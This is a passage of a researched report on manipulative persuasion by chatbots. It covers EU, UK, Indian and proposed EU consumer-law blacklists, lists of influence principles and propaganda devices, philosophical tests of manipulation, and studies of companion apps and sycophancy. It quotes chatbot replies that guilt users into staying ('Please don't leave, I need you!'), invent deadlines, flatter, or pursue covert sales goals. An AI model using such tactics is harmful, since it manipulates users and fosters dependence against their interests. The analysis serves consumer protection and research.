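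"Alone" is too strong, because the second version also earned points for success, was given each participant's personality traits, and was told to consider the vulnerabilities that went with them. It may have flattered and hurried people without a list, since a language model's training text describes such tactics many times. The researchers reported which strategies were used only for the third version, so the results don't show how far the two versions differed in practice. Each group also made only about 114 purchase decisions, too few to rule out a true difference of ten percentage points between the two manipulative versions.

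The study also tests bias catalogs only indirectly. None of the 11 strategies is anchoring, a decoy or a default, although one, presenting drawbacks as benefits, is a kind of framing. And the participants had nothing of their own at stake.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) studied a small but real decision. People browsed a catalog of e-books and chose one to receive after the experiment. When the researchers told a chatbot to nudge people towards sponsored books and put no limits on its methods, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, well above the rates in two conditions where sponsored books were only placed among the options.

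Participants could then keep the book or take $1 instead, and the share who kept it didn't differ significantly between the conditions. The chatbot had changed which book people chose but apparently hadn't left them with one they valued less. But choosing a book over $1 is a weak test of how much people value it, and they might be less content with a sponsored loan.

### What the catalogs add

Bias catalogs draw attention to influence that a search for bad wording would miss. A chatbot can list an expensive plan first, include a pointless third option or assume the user agrees unless they object, all in polite and accurate sentences. A tester can't tell from one reply whether this is a pattern, but could send the same request 1,000 times, with and without a commission for the expensive plan, and count how often that plan comes first.

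The catalogs don't measure danger, because the size of an effect in a laboratory is unrelated to what people stand to lose. Anchoring greatly changed people's guesses about the height of Everest, but this did no harm. If a default renewed an unwanted $100 subscription for only 1.4% of a million users, they would lose $1.4 million in total. The same default would help patients if it renewed a prescription they needed, yet its entry in the catalog would be identical. Sabour and colleagues' results suggest that a developer should first find out what goal the operator has given the chatbot, since that made far more difference than the list of strategies.

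## Which manipulative practices does consumer law list, and do the lists reach chatbots?

Consumer law has its own lists of manipulative practices, and authorities can fine companies for using a listed practice. Europe's main list is in an annex to the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which governs how businesses treat consumers before, during and after a sale. The directive also contains broader tests for unlisted practices.

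### From the general clause to the blacklist

The general clause is the broadest test. According to EU Monitor's summary, a practice is unfair if it is contrary to professional diligence and likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Professional diligence is the skill and care people can reasonably expect from an honest trader. The average consumer is an imagined person who is reasonably well informed and attentive. If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, such as children, the authority considers an average member of that group instead.

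In a 2024 case about Compass Banca, an Italian lender, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions. But it held that offering a loan together with unrelated insurance isn't aggressive in all circumstances, so an authority can't win a case just by naming a bias.

Two narrower tests cover misleading and aggressive practices. A trader can mislead by giving false information, by presenting true information deceptively, or by leaving out something the consumer needs to know. An aggressive practice significantly limits someone's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence, which means using a position of power to apply pressure. Under either test, the practice must also cause, or be likely to cause, the average consumer to take a "transactional decision", such as buying, paying or cancelling, that they would not otherwise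 have taken.

An authority only has to show a likely effect, so it doesn't have to find a customer who changed their mind. But it does have to argue about how an imagined customer would react, and the trader can dispute that argument.

The blacklist removes that argument because it bans the listed practices in all circumstances. The European Union said it included a full list to provide greater legal certainty. The list had 31 items in 2005, and lawmakers added four in 2019 and 12 in 2024, for a total of 47. Most of the 2024 additions, which have applied since September 2026, concern environmental claims and how long products last. The items below are closer to the cues on AI lists.

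| Blacklisted practice | What the trader does | Similar item on AI lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False time limit | Falsely says an offer will end very soon, to get an immediate decision | False urgency |
| Exaggerated danger | Makes a materially inaccurate claim about the risk to a family's personal security if they don't buy | Appeals to fear |
| Fake reviews | Posts or commissions false reviews, or misrepresents real ones | Bandwagon |
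| Unchecked reviews | Says reviews come from real customers without taking reasonable steps to check | Bandwagon |
| Persistent solicitation | Keeps making unwanted approaches by phone, email or other remote media | None among the eight cues of 2026 |
| Plea for a livelihood | Explicitly says that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if the consumer doesn't buy | Appeals to guilt |

The annex gives no psychological source for any of these items, so the matches are only resemblances. The ban on false time limits overlaps with Cialdini's scarcity principle but does not cover honest deadlines. The ban on pleading for a livelihood, however, applies even if the trader really is about to go bankrupt.

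### What a ban without proof of effect costs

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a million visitors that a pillow's €40 price ends at midnight, though the shop has no plans to raise it. If 2% of them buy the pillow only because of the deadline, the shop gains 20,000 sales worth €800,000.

To use the blacklist, an authority needs the chat records, the price history and grounds for concluding that the shop wanted to hurry people. It doesn't need to know about the 2% who bought because of the deadline. Under the test for misleading practices, it would also have to argue that the deadline was likely to change an average consumer's decision, and the shop would point to the other 98%.

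The blacklist therefore works like a count of manipulative cues, whereas the broader tests concern efficacy, though they require only a likely effect, not a measured one. A company could defend itself under the broader tests by citing a result like that of Akbulut and colleagues, who found that extra cues made little or no detectable difference to persuasion. Such a result would be irrelevant under the blacklist.

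An authority also has an advantage over a rater who sees only a transcript. The directive requires EU countries to let courts and authorities demand evidence for a trader's factual claims, and treat a claim as inaccurate if the trader can't supply it. An authority can therefore require a company to show that a deadline is real, which many raters can't determine.

This certainty comes with narrow coverage. A seller who says "my daughter will be heartbroken if you don't buy this" has not mentioned a job or livelihood, so the item doesn't apply. Adding new practices to the list also requires new legislation. Legislators added fake reviews 14 years after the directive, long after online shoppers had begun to rely on reviews. Until then, authorities had to use the broader tests.

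### Britain and India

Britain copied the EU list while it was a member and has since changed it. Schedule 20 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* lists 32 banned practices, which Taylor Wessing (2024) notes build on the list in the earlier British regulations. The main addition is a ban on fake reviews, reviews that hide that the reviewer was rewarded, and companies helping others break the rule. Ministers can add practices by regulation, without a new Act.

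Enforcement has changed more than the list. *The DMCC Act and consumer protection* (Driscoll and Roake, 2025) explains that since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies itself, up to £300,000 or 10% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 it opened its first consumer cases under the Act, including one about whether a retailer's timed sales ended when it said they would.

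India's list is closer to designers' vocabulary. The Central Consumer Protection Authority's 2023 guidelines name 13 dark patterns and apply to platforms, advertisers and sellers. False urgency covers untrue claims about popularity, time and stock. Confirm shaming means using fear, shame, ridicule or guilt to push someone into buying or keeping a subscription. Nagging means disrupting someone with repeated requests to bring about a transaction.

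India's rule against confirm shaming fits chatbots much better than the EU's ban on telling consumers that the trader's livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. If a customer declines insurance and a chatbot replies, "Most parents wouldn't take that risk with their children", the reply could count as confirm shaming in India but matches nothing on the current EU blacklist. India's wider wording also makes disputes more likely, because someone has to decide whether a sentence was meant to create guilt or give a fair warning. The Indian guidelines include examples of each pattern, but only as guidance, not as a binding interpretation of the law.

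### The AI Act asks for more harm and less detail

Unlike a blacklist, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act names only broad kinds of technique, and it bans them only when they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A second ban, on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, has the same harm requirement.

The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines supply some of the missing detail. They cover physical, psychological and financial harm, and the assessment takes into account how severe, lasting and widespread the harm is. One of their examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally attached and encourages addiction-like behaviour. They exclude lawful persuasion from the ban.

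The pillow would make a poor case under Article 5 because each buyer lost at most €40 and received a pillow. The Act also covers harm to groups, so an authority could cite the €800,000 total, but it would have a far easier case under the blacklist. The law firm Goodwin (2025) cites chatbots as an example of how little consumer technology the Act covers, since most chatbots face only minimal obligations.

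| Rule | How it describes practices | What an authority must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU blacklist | 47 specific items | The trader did what the item describes |
| EU tests for misleading and aggressive practices | General descriptions | The practice was also likely to change the average consumer's decision |
| UK Schedule 20 | 32 specific items | The trader did what the item describes |
| India's 2023 guidelines | 13 named dark patterns | The platform, advertiser or seller used one of them |
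| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Broad kinds of technique | Distorted behaviour, or the aim of distorting it, and actual or likely significant harm |

Article 5 does have the advantage of not being limited to commerce, so it could apply to a chatbot that manipulates voters or spreads a dangerous belief. Consumer law could apply to these cases only if someone is promoting, selling or supplying a product.

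### Trader, practice and invitation

A chatbot can't be a trader, because a trader is a person or company acting for business purposes, or someone acting on their behalf. If a shop runs its own chatbot, the shop is the trader. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about fares. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

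A general-purpose assistant is harder to classify. Its developer is a trader when it sells subscriptions, but may not be one when the assistant recommends a tent from an unrelated shop. In 2013 the Court of Justice refused to apply the directive to a newspaper publisher that had printed sponsored articles for other companies, because the publisher wasn't promoting its own product. The directive seems even less likely to apply to a developer that receives nothing from the shop. The argument that the developer is acting on the shop's behalf is much stronger if the shop pays for recommendations.

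A commercial practice is anything a trader does or says that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which the cable company UPC had given a Hungarian customer the wrong end date for a billing period. The court held that one wrong answer to one customer could be a misleading practice, even if the company made an honest mistake. The ruling matters for chatbots because each user may get a different answer. The DSA Observatory (2026) nevertheless wants lawmakers to widen the definition to cover all the influences, designs and interactions that people meet online.

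The third term, "invitation to purchase", means a commercial communication that gives a product's characteristics and price in a way that enables someone to buy it. "This two-person tent costs €120. Shall I order it?" is an invitation to purchase, but "You might enjoy camping" isn't. Kangs Solicitors say the British version covers essentially any communication meant to persuade a consumer to buy. That seems too broad, because the Act's definition also refers to characteristics and price.

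A chatbot might describe a tent in its second reply and give the price in its sixth. A court would probably read the replies together, since otherwise a company could avoid its duties by spreading an offer over several messages.

An invitation to purchase must include certain facts, including the seller's identity and the full price. In Britain, leaving one out is unfair even without evidence that it affected anyone's decision. This makes some card stacking easier to detect, because a tester can check an offer against the law's list. But the list covers only facts that every buyer needs, so the check won't reveal that a chatbot failed to mention a better tent.

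### Three blacklist items in a conversation

The ban on false time limits clearly covers a shop's chatbot that invents a midnight deadline to close a sale. It is less clear whether the ban applies if the model made up the deadline by accident, because it covers false statements made "in order to elicit an immediate decision", and the company could say that nobody had that purpose. An authority might then have to rely on the test for misleading practices. Under the UPC ruling, an honest mistake is no defence to that test. The company's claim of an accident would be weaker if it had trained or instructed the model to increase sales.

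**A plea for a livelihood.** A companion chatbot might tell a user who wants to cancel, "If you leave, I'll be all alone". This item wouldn't apply, because the chatbot isn't the trader and has no job to lose. It would apply if the chatbot said that its developers would lose their jobs unless the user subscribed. An authority could treat the chatbot's plea as undue influence, but it would have to show that the company had used a position of power over the user and that the pressure was likely to affect the decision to cancel.

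**Persistent solicitation.** A daily notification offering a discount to someone who has already refused it fits this category well. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that advertisements displayed among someone's emails can count as persistent and unwanted solicitation if they appear often enough and the person hasn't agreed to them. Repeated sales offers inside a chat are a less clear case, because the user opened the conversation, though not to get the same offer repeatedly. A notification that reads "I miss you" is even harder to classify, because it invites the user to talk and a company could deny that it was soliciting anything.

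These items cover shopping chatbots far better than companion chatbots, because lawmakers wrote them for sellers who want a purchase. A companion app may instead earn its money from people continuing to use it.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in all 27 member states. According to the explanatory text of the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new law would keep the directive's general clause, tests and blacklist. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Under the proposal, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

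Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the blacklist would grow to 62 items, ten of them dark patterns. One is presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, which resembles the "confirm shaming" on India's list. Other examples in Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) are false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. The campaign group EDRi (2026) had asked for a general ban on "emotionally manipulative framing", which would cover far more of what a chatbot can say.

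The proposal also contains a general ban on designing or operating an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A chat window is presumably an interface, but lawyers could dispute whether one manipulative sentence from a chatbot means the company designed or operated the interface that way.

The Commission could add dark patterns to the list without a new law, which should shorten delays like the one over fake reviews. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, not just the digital part. They also note that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. An authority could then challenge a companion chatbot that pressures users to keep talking, even if they never bought anything.

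Under separate rules for shopping agents, a consumer would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some, or none. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes an exception for conflicts of interest. If a merchant pays the agent's provider for proposing a contract, the agent would have to disclose the payment and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer chose. An authority could enforce this by tracing payments, without labelling any of the agent's sentences as manipulative. The rule fits the finding by Sabour and colleagues that a chatbot's hidden goal mattered much more than a list of strategies.

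Adults would also be able to switch off features that encourage compulsive use. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for EDRi, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. This is a serious problem for companion chatbots, because the people most attached to one are probably the least likely to look for the switch.

### Rules for companion chatbots

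The Commission had already proposed the KIDS Act in September 2026, which would require AI companions that minors can use, and general chatbots, to avoid simulating relationships with children in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a company could test for harm that takes months to appear. Like the AI Act, the proposal describes a result and leaves companies to work out which behaviour produces it. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

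Legal action so far has mostly relied on other kinds of law. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists settlements in five wrongful-death cases, a 67-page complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission and a €5 million Italian fine against the companion app Replika. The fine was for breaches of data protection law, including inadequate age checks.

Most early American state laws on companion chatbots require warnings and safeguards but do not ban techniques. New York requires operators to remind users that they are talking to a machine and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243 imposes similar duties, requires reminders every three hours for users known to be minors, and lets injured users sue. An earlier draft of the California bill would have restricted giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed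 that part before passing the bill.

Washington's House Bill 2225, due to take effect in January 2027, comes closer to a blacklist. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when the user is a minor. Its examples include excessive praise meant to create attachment, feigned loneliness or guilt when the user tries to leave, and requests for purchases to keep the relationship going. A tester could look for all three in a transcript without measuring dependency. But this part of the law would not protect adults from the same techniques.

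## Can neutral influence principles and condemned propaganda devices share one list?

Every item on a consumer-law blacklist is a practice that lawmakers decided to ban. Lists written for AI are more mixed, because some items resemble Cialdini's principles of influence and others resemble the propaganda devices of 1937. In several cases, a principle and a device describe nearly the same act.

| What the speaker does | Cialdini's principle | Propaganda device |
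| --- | --- | --- |
| Points out that many others have made the same choice | Social proof | Band wagon |
| Cites the approval of someone the listener respects | Authority | Testimonial |
| Stresses a likeness to the listener | Liking | Plain folks |
| Appeals to a group they both belong to | Unity | Flag-waving, a later label |

An influence principle is a claim about listeners, for example that people look to others when deciding what to do, whereas calling something a propaganda device criticizes the speaker. Both labels can apply to the same sentence, so a tick beside "bandwagon" on a merged list could mean either that a chatbot mentioned other people's choices or that it did something wrong.

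PUPPET, the list of 17 tactics in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, treats flattery and liking as one tactic, although people can like someone who has never flattered them. Its example of scarcity begins "Not many people are doing this", while its bandwagon tactic covers claims that something is popular. A chatbot that tells users how many people chose an option could therefore be marked as using one of these tactics whether the number is high or low.

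Even a list of examples of manipulation can include a neutral influence principle. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry listed doing someone a small favour before making a request, which applies Cialdini's principle of reciprocity. The current version lists nagging instead.

The ambiguity matters because researchers treat matches with a list as signs of harm. Akbulut and colleagues use the rate of manipulative cues as a proxy for process harm, but their "doubt in environment" cue also covers fair warnings about a bad news report. In one test, they told the model only to help a simulated user reach a decision. The judge found cues in 1.9% of replies, and doubt in environment was more prominent among those cues than when the model was trying to persuade. Some of the flagged replies may have been honest advice.

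The resulting error is probably small for policy topics, because the rate rose to 22.3% when the model had a covert goal and to 64.5% when the researchers also told it to use the cues. The error could be much larger for a shopping chatbot, since there are often honest reasons to mention deadlines and best-sellers.

### One message, four lists

Suppose a cloud storage company's chatbot tells a customer, "Most customers in your position choose the Plus plan, and the price rises tonight." The table shows how a rater might label this message.

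| List | Both statements true | Both statements false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1937 devices | Band wagon | Band wagon, card stacking |
| Cialdini's principles | Social proof, scarcity | Social proof, scarcity |
| Catalog of cognitive biases | Bandwagon effect, loss aversion | Bandwagon effect, loss aversion |
| Eight AI cues | Social conformity pressure; false urgency by its definition, but not by its name | Social conformity pressure, false urgency |

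Miller's definition of card stacking includes lies, so it fits the false version. The Lees' broader definition could fit the true version too, because the chatbot gives two facts in favour of the Plus plan and none against it. On that reading, none of the 1937 labels would change.

Cialdini would condemn the false version as counterfeit evidence, but he would give it the same labels as the true one. The labels describe why the message might work, and it works the same way on a customer who believes a lie. Even the true version might fail his later test of whether the persuader manufactured the situation, because the company sets its own prices and can create a deadline whenever it likes.

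The bias labels don't change either, since they describe the customer's thinking. Applying them at all may be a mistake, because if the price really is going up, buying today saves money for anyone who wants the plan.

Akbulut and colleagues chose the eight cues to detect manipulation, so the cues should do better. But they define false urgency so loosely that a rater who follows the definition would tick the cue for both versions. A rater would tick it only for the false version if they went by the cue's name instead.

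El-Sayed and colleagues' description of social conformity pressure includes statements about what most other people do, whether or not they are true. A strict rater might not count mentioning other customers as pressure, but that would remove the cue from both the true and the invented version. Either way, an invented popularity claim scores the same as a true one.

Checking the facts wouldn't settle every case. Suppose both statements are true, but the customer, who has said that money is tight, uses only a tenth of the storage on a cheaper plan. The message could still hurry the customer into a bad purchase. Philosophers have proposed several tests that might explain what is wrong with it.

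### Four tests of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The false storage message could meet this definition if the customer doesn't discover the lie, and so could the true one if the company had worked out that this customer buys impulsively late at night and sent the message then.

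*Online Manipulation* (2019) discusses advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers. An advertisement can be accurate even when the person who sees it doesn't know why it appeared.

Their test also separates manipulation from coercion, because a threat works only if the target knows about it. But Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation can be just as open. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. This looks like a manipulative guilt trip, even though he hides nothing.

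Klenk also points out an odd consequence of requiring successful concealment. A car salesperson who plays on a buyer's pride would be manipulating the buyer only if the buyer didn't notice. A rater would then have to label the same chatbot reply differently depending on how alert each user was. Counting attempts at concealment would avoid this, but it wouldn't cover Janice's father.

Akbulut and colleagues draw on a different idea, the philosopher Robert Noggle's view that manipulation puts someone into a "faulty mental state". The fault can be a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, such as panic about a one-euro price rise. This helps explain how the true storage message could be manipulative. The customer would believe only true things, but the company might be counting on more alarm than the price rise deserves.

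The difficulty is deciding whose standards define a fault. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes an influential version of Noggle's account, in which manipulators try to make people violate what the manipulators themselves regard as the norms of belief, desire or emotion. Janice's father thinks she ought to feel guilty, so by his standards he isn't leading her into a fault. If raters used a common standard instead, they would have to agree on how much guilt or alarm each situation deserves.

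Another approach is to ask whether the influence engages the person's reason. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, notes that bioethicists usually treat manipulation as everything between rational persuasion and coercion. El-Sayed and colleagues adopt Blumenthal-Barby's division of manipulation into two forms. Reason-bypassing influence works outside the person's awareness. Reason-countering influence stirs up an emotion or desire that the person notices but which goes against their considered judgement.

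The false storage message may do neither. A customer who believes it can reason well and conclude that buying now makes sense, since similar people chose this plan and waiting costs money. The test would then miss an ordinary lie. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this by including misrepresentation separately in their definition.

A test based on reason can also classify legitimate influence as manipulation. Klenk makes this objection to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who considers an action manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage someone's capacity for reflection. People often have good reasons to respond without reflecting. Someone who shouts "Car!" at a pedestrian leaves no time for deliberation but isn't manipulating anyone.

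Klenk proposes that persuaders act manipulatively if they want a certain result and choose their method without caring whether it reveals any reasons the other person has to go along. Suppose the storage company tried 20 messages and kept the one that sold the most upgrades. That message would be manipulative even if every word were true, because the company would have used it whether or not it helped customers see a reason to upgrade. The same words wouldn't be manipulative if the company had chosen them to show customers running out of space why they might need to upgrade.

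This definition covers much ordinary selling. Klenk accepts that and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. Parents, for example, often influence young children without showing them the reasons. The reply is consistent, but it brings back the problem of the merged list, because a rater who finds manipulation still hasn't shown that anyone did something wrong.

Klenk also suspected that machines might be unable to aim at revealing reasons, partly because most AI systems in 2021 couldn't understand causes. That argument is weak for current chatbots, which routinely explain causes and reasons. But it is still hard to tell what a chatbot, or the company that trained it, was aiming at.

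The philosophers' tests are most useful for true messages, because a rater can already object to a message they know is false. For true messages, though, the result depends on things a rater can't determine from the message alone, such as the customer's awareness, how much alarm is appropriate, or why the company chose the wording.

### Three ways to repair a merged list

One solution is for each cue's definition to include what makes it wrong. Akbulut and colleagues already do this for some cues, including appeals to fear and false promises. They could likewise define false urgency as claiming a deadline or shortage that doesn't exist.

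They could also limit social conformity pressure to threats of disapproval and false claims about what others do. With both changes, the true storage message would get no ticks and the false one would get two.

A rater would then need facts from outside the conversation, and the words "in your position" make those facts harder to check. Suppose 550 of the company's 1,000 customers chose the Plus plan, but only 60 of the 200 who store as little as this customer did. Although it is true that most customers chose the plan (55%), the claim is false for customers "in your position" if "position" means storage use (30%). The company could look for another group, such as customers of the same age, that makes the claim true.

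The company also controls the deadline, so it could make the message true by raising the price at midnight and lowering it again a week later. Sending a true message to the customer who is short of money would also be acceptable under the new definitions.

Grading mechanisms by risk takes much less information, because a rater only has to recognise the mechanism. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that they can rank mechanisms without considering context, since damage to someone's autonomy is harmful in itself. On their scale, the storage message's popularity claim counts as social conformity pressure, which is higher risk. Presenting the price rise as a loss is intermediate risk, and tailoring the message to the customer's position is lower risk.

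But the popularity claim already has the highest rank when it is true, so it can't rank higher when it is false. The ranking also has no rule for combining the three grades, although El-Sayed and colleagues expect the risk to depend on how features work together. Personalisation is low-risk by itself, for example, but it can direct fearmongering at someone prone to anxiety. These faults matter little to the researchers, who use the ranking only to decide which mechanisms to tackle first, but they would matter a lot if a company used the grades to judge individual replies.

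Under the framework behind PUPPET, one first decides whether something is manipulation and then, separately, whether it is right or wrong. The second judgment depends on whose interests the influence serves, how vulnerable the user is, whether the user can undo the decision, and how much power each side has.

The study's chatbot could use the same tactics for harmful and helpful hidden goals. A tactic that made a lonely user more dependent on the chatbot could also encourage healthy ways of coping, so its label couldn't show which goal it served. *The Hidden Puppet Master* also notes that steering someone away from a considered personal choice may be paternalistic even if it benefits society.

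The separation is incomplete, however, because PUPPET's first question already uses the word "manipulation" and some of its tactics have loaded names such as "gaslighting". A better version would start with plain descriptions, such as "reports what other people chose" and "states a deadline", and use separate columns to record whether the statement is true, whose interests it serves and what the user could lose.

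Principles and devices could share a list like this because its descriptions would be neutral and its judgements visible. The true storage message would have the same description for every customer. It would help someone who is running out of space and can cancel within 30 days. It would be much harder to defend if the chatbot sent it to the customer with little money and a nearly empty account, especially if the plan came with a two-year contract.

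Judgements about purpose can be at least as consistent as labels for tactics. PUPPET's annotators agreed much more on how strongly the chatbot pursued its hidden goal (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.80) than on its tactics (0.47), although the figure for goals comes from only 17 conversations. Outside an experiment, a rater may not know what goal to look for.

To fill in every column, a rater would need the company's sales and price records, its instructions to the model, and some knowledge of the customer's needs and finances. The company has the records and instructions, and the customer may have told the chatbot the rest. An outside rater with only the transcript would often have to enter "unknown". A company that publishes a low rate of manipulation should therefore also publish how many replies its raters couldn't judge.

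## Which emotional and relationship tactics do the classic lists leave out?

The storage company needed only one message to make a sale, but the operator of a companion chatbot may want someone to come back every evening for years. The chatbot can build this kind of influence slowly, by making the user feel guilty whenever they leave, seeming to need them, flattering them for weeks, and discouraging them in small ways from seeing other people.

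Several of the older lists include guilt and flattery, and some of their examples involve people who know each other. Cialdini's Tupperware host sells to friends, and a father on Marwell and Schmitt's list says his son owes him. But both use an existing relationship to get something else, a sale or some homework. Propagandists addressed crowds, and door-to-door salespeople often met a customer only once, so the people who studied them had little reason to list ways of making a relationship harder to leave.

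### Saying goodbye to a companion app

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the point at which users end a conversation. Many people close a chatbot without saying goodbye, but some take leave of it as they would of a person. In three sets of chat logs, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a farewell, and farewells were more common in longer conversations.

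The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two researchers labelled 200 replies from each app. They found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in those from Flourish, a wellness app. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish; across all six apps, the rate is 31%.

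Next, 1,161 people chatted with a purpose-built AI companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. It replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five tactics, worded as in the apps. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined getting one of these replies from an app they used and rated how likely they were to stop using it.

| Reply to a goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time before leaving | Intention to quit (0–100) |
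| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary farewell | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint of something to come | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going", while pretending to grab the user's arm | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 48 |
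| Display of need | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics. The ordinary farewell in the quitting experiment was "Okay. That's all for now."

All five tactics kept people chatting longer. The paper's claim of "up to 14×" more engagement refers to messages, and the increase is smaller than it sounds because the baseline was low. People who got the ordinary farewell sent an average of 0.23 more messages, while those who got the hint sent 3.6 and stayed about 80 seconds longer.

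Curiosity helped explain why the hint worked. Anger led people to write more but not to stay longer, which is consistent with a quick protest. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra time or messages with any tactic. Among people who kept writing after the pretend grab, about a third reacted badly, with replies such as "Are you threatening me?", compared with only 4% after the hint. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three quarters of people repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite.

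The tactic that kept people longest therefore did the company no detectable harm. Users may punish an app for pressuring them to stay, but complaints are unlikely to stop companies from using well-placed hints.

None of these people had a relationship with the chatbot. The hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, but guilt may require more closeness than a 15-minute chat can create. The study is good evidence about well-timed sentences, most of which a rater can recognise in a single reply if they also see the goodbye. Studying influence that builds up over weeks would require different experiments.

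### Flattery and agreement

Sycophancy looks harmless in any one message. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts where a Reddit community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

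In their most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In a related experiment with written scenarios, a warm, human-like tone did not significantly change people's judgements of the conflict. The endorsement affected them, so a check for gushing language could miss the problem.

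However, the comparison chatbot disapproved of what users had done, so part of the difference between the groups could come from criticism making people more apologetic. The experiment also covered only one conversation.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal dilemmas in which easy agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

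The sycophantic group's preference for advice from friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70), though this measure was exploratory. They spent no less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no different.

These effects are small, but the researchers had told the chatbot only to agree with users and had not told it to discourage other relationships. A tester looking for criticism of the user's friends could find none and miss this shift.

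In another study, with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. This fits poorly with the larger effects Cheng and colleagues reported. The two teams asked different questions, but the lack of a neutral chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' study may explain some of the gap.

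### Attachment over a month

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested attachment more directly. They adjusted a model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", a trait that included joking, claiming emotions and showing interest in the user. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

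At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the 20th session, that advantage had shrunk to four points. Across the month, the relationship-seeking versions left people six points sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future. Moderate versions had the strongest effects, and the most intense one put people off.

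The researchers also tracked people's "liking" (how engaging and likeable they found the chatbot) and "wanting" (how sad they were when conversations ended). For 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers consider a sign of dependence. About four more people in every 100 showed this pattern with a relationship-seeking chatbot than with a relationship-avoiding one. The difference was about nine in every 100 when people also talked about personal matters instead of politics.

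"Dependence" may be too strong a word for this. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and it is normal to be sorry when something ends. The relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once.

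Other results are harder to fit together:

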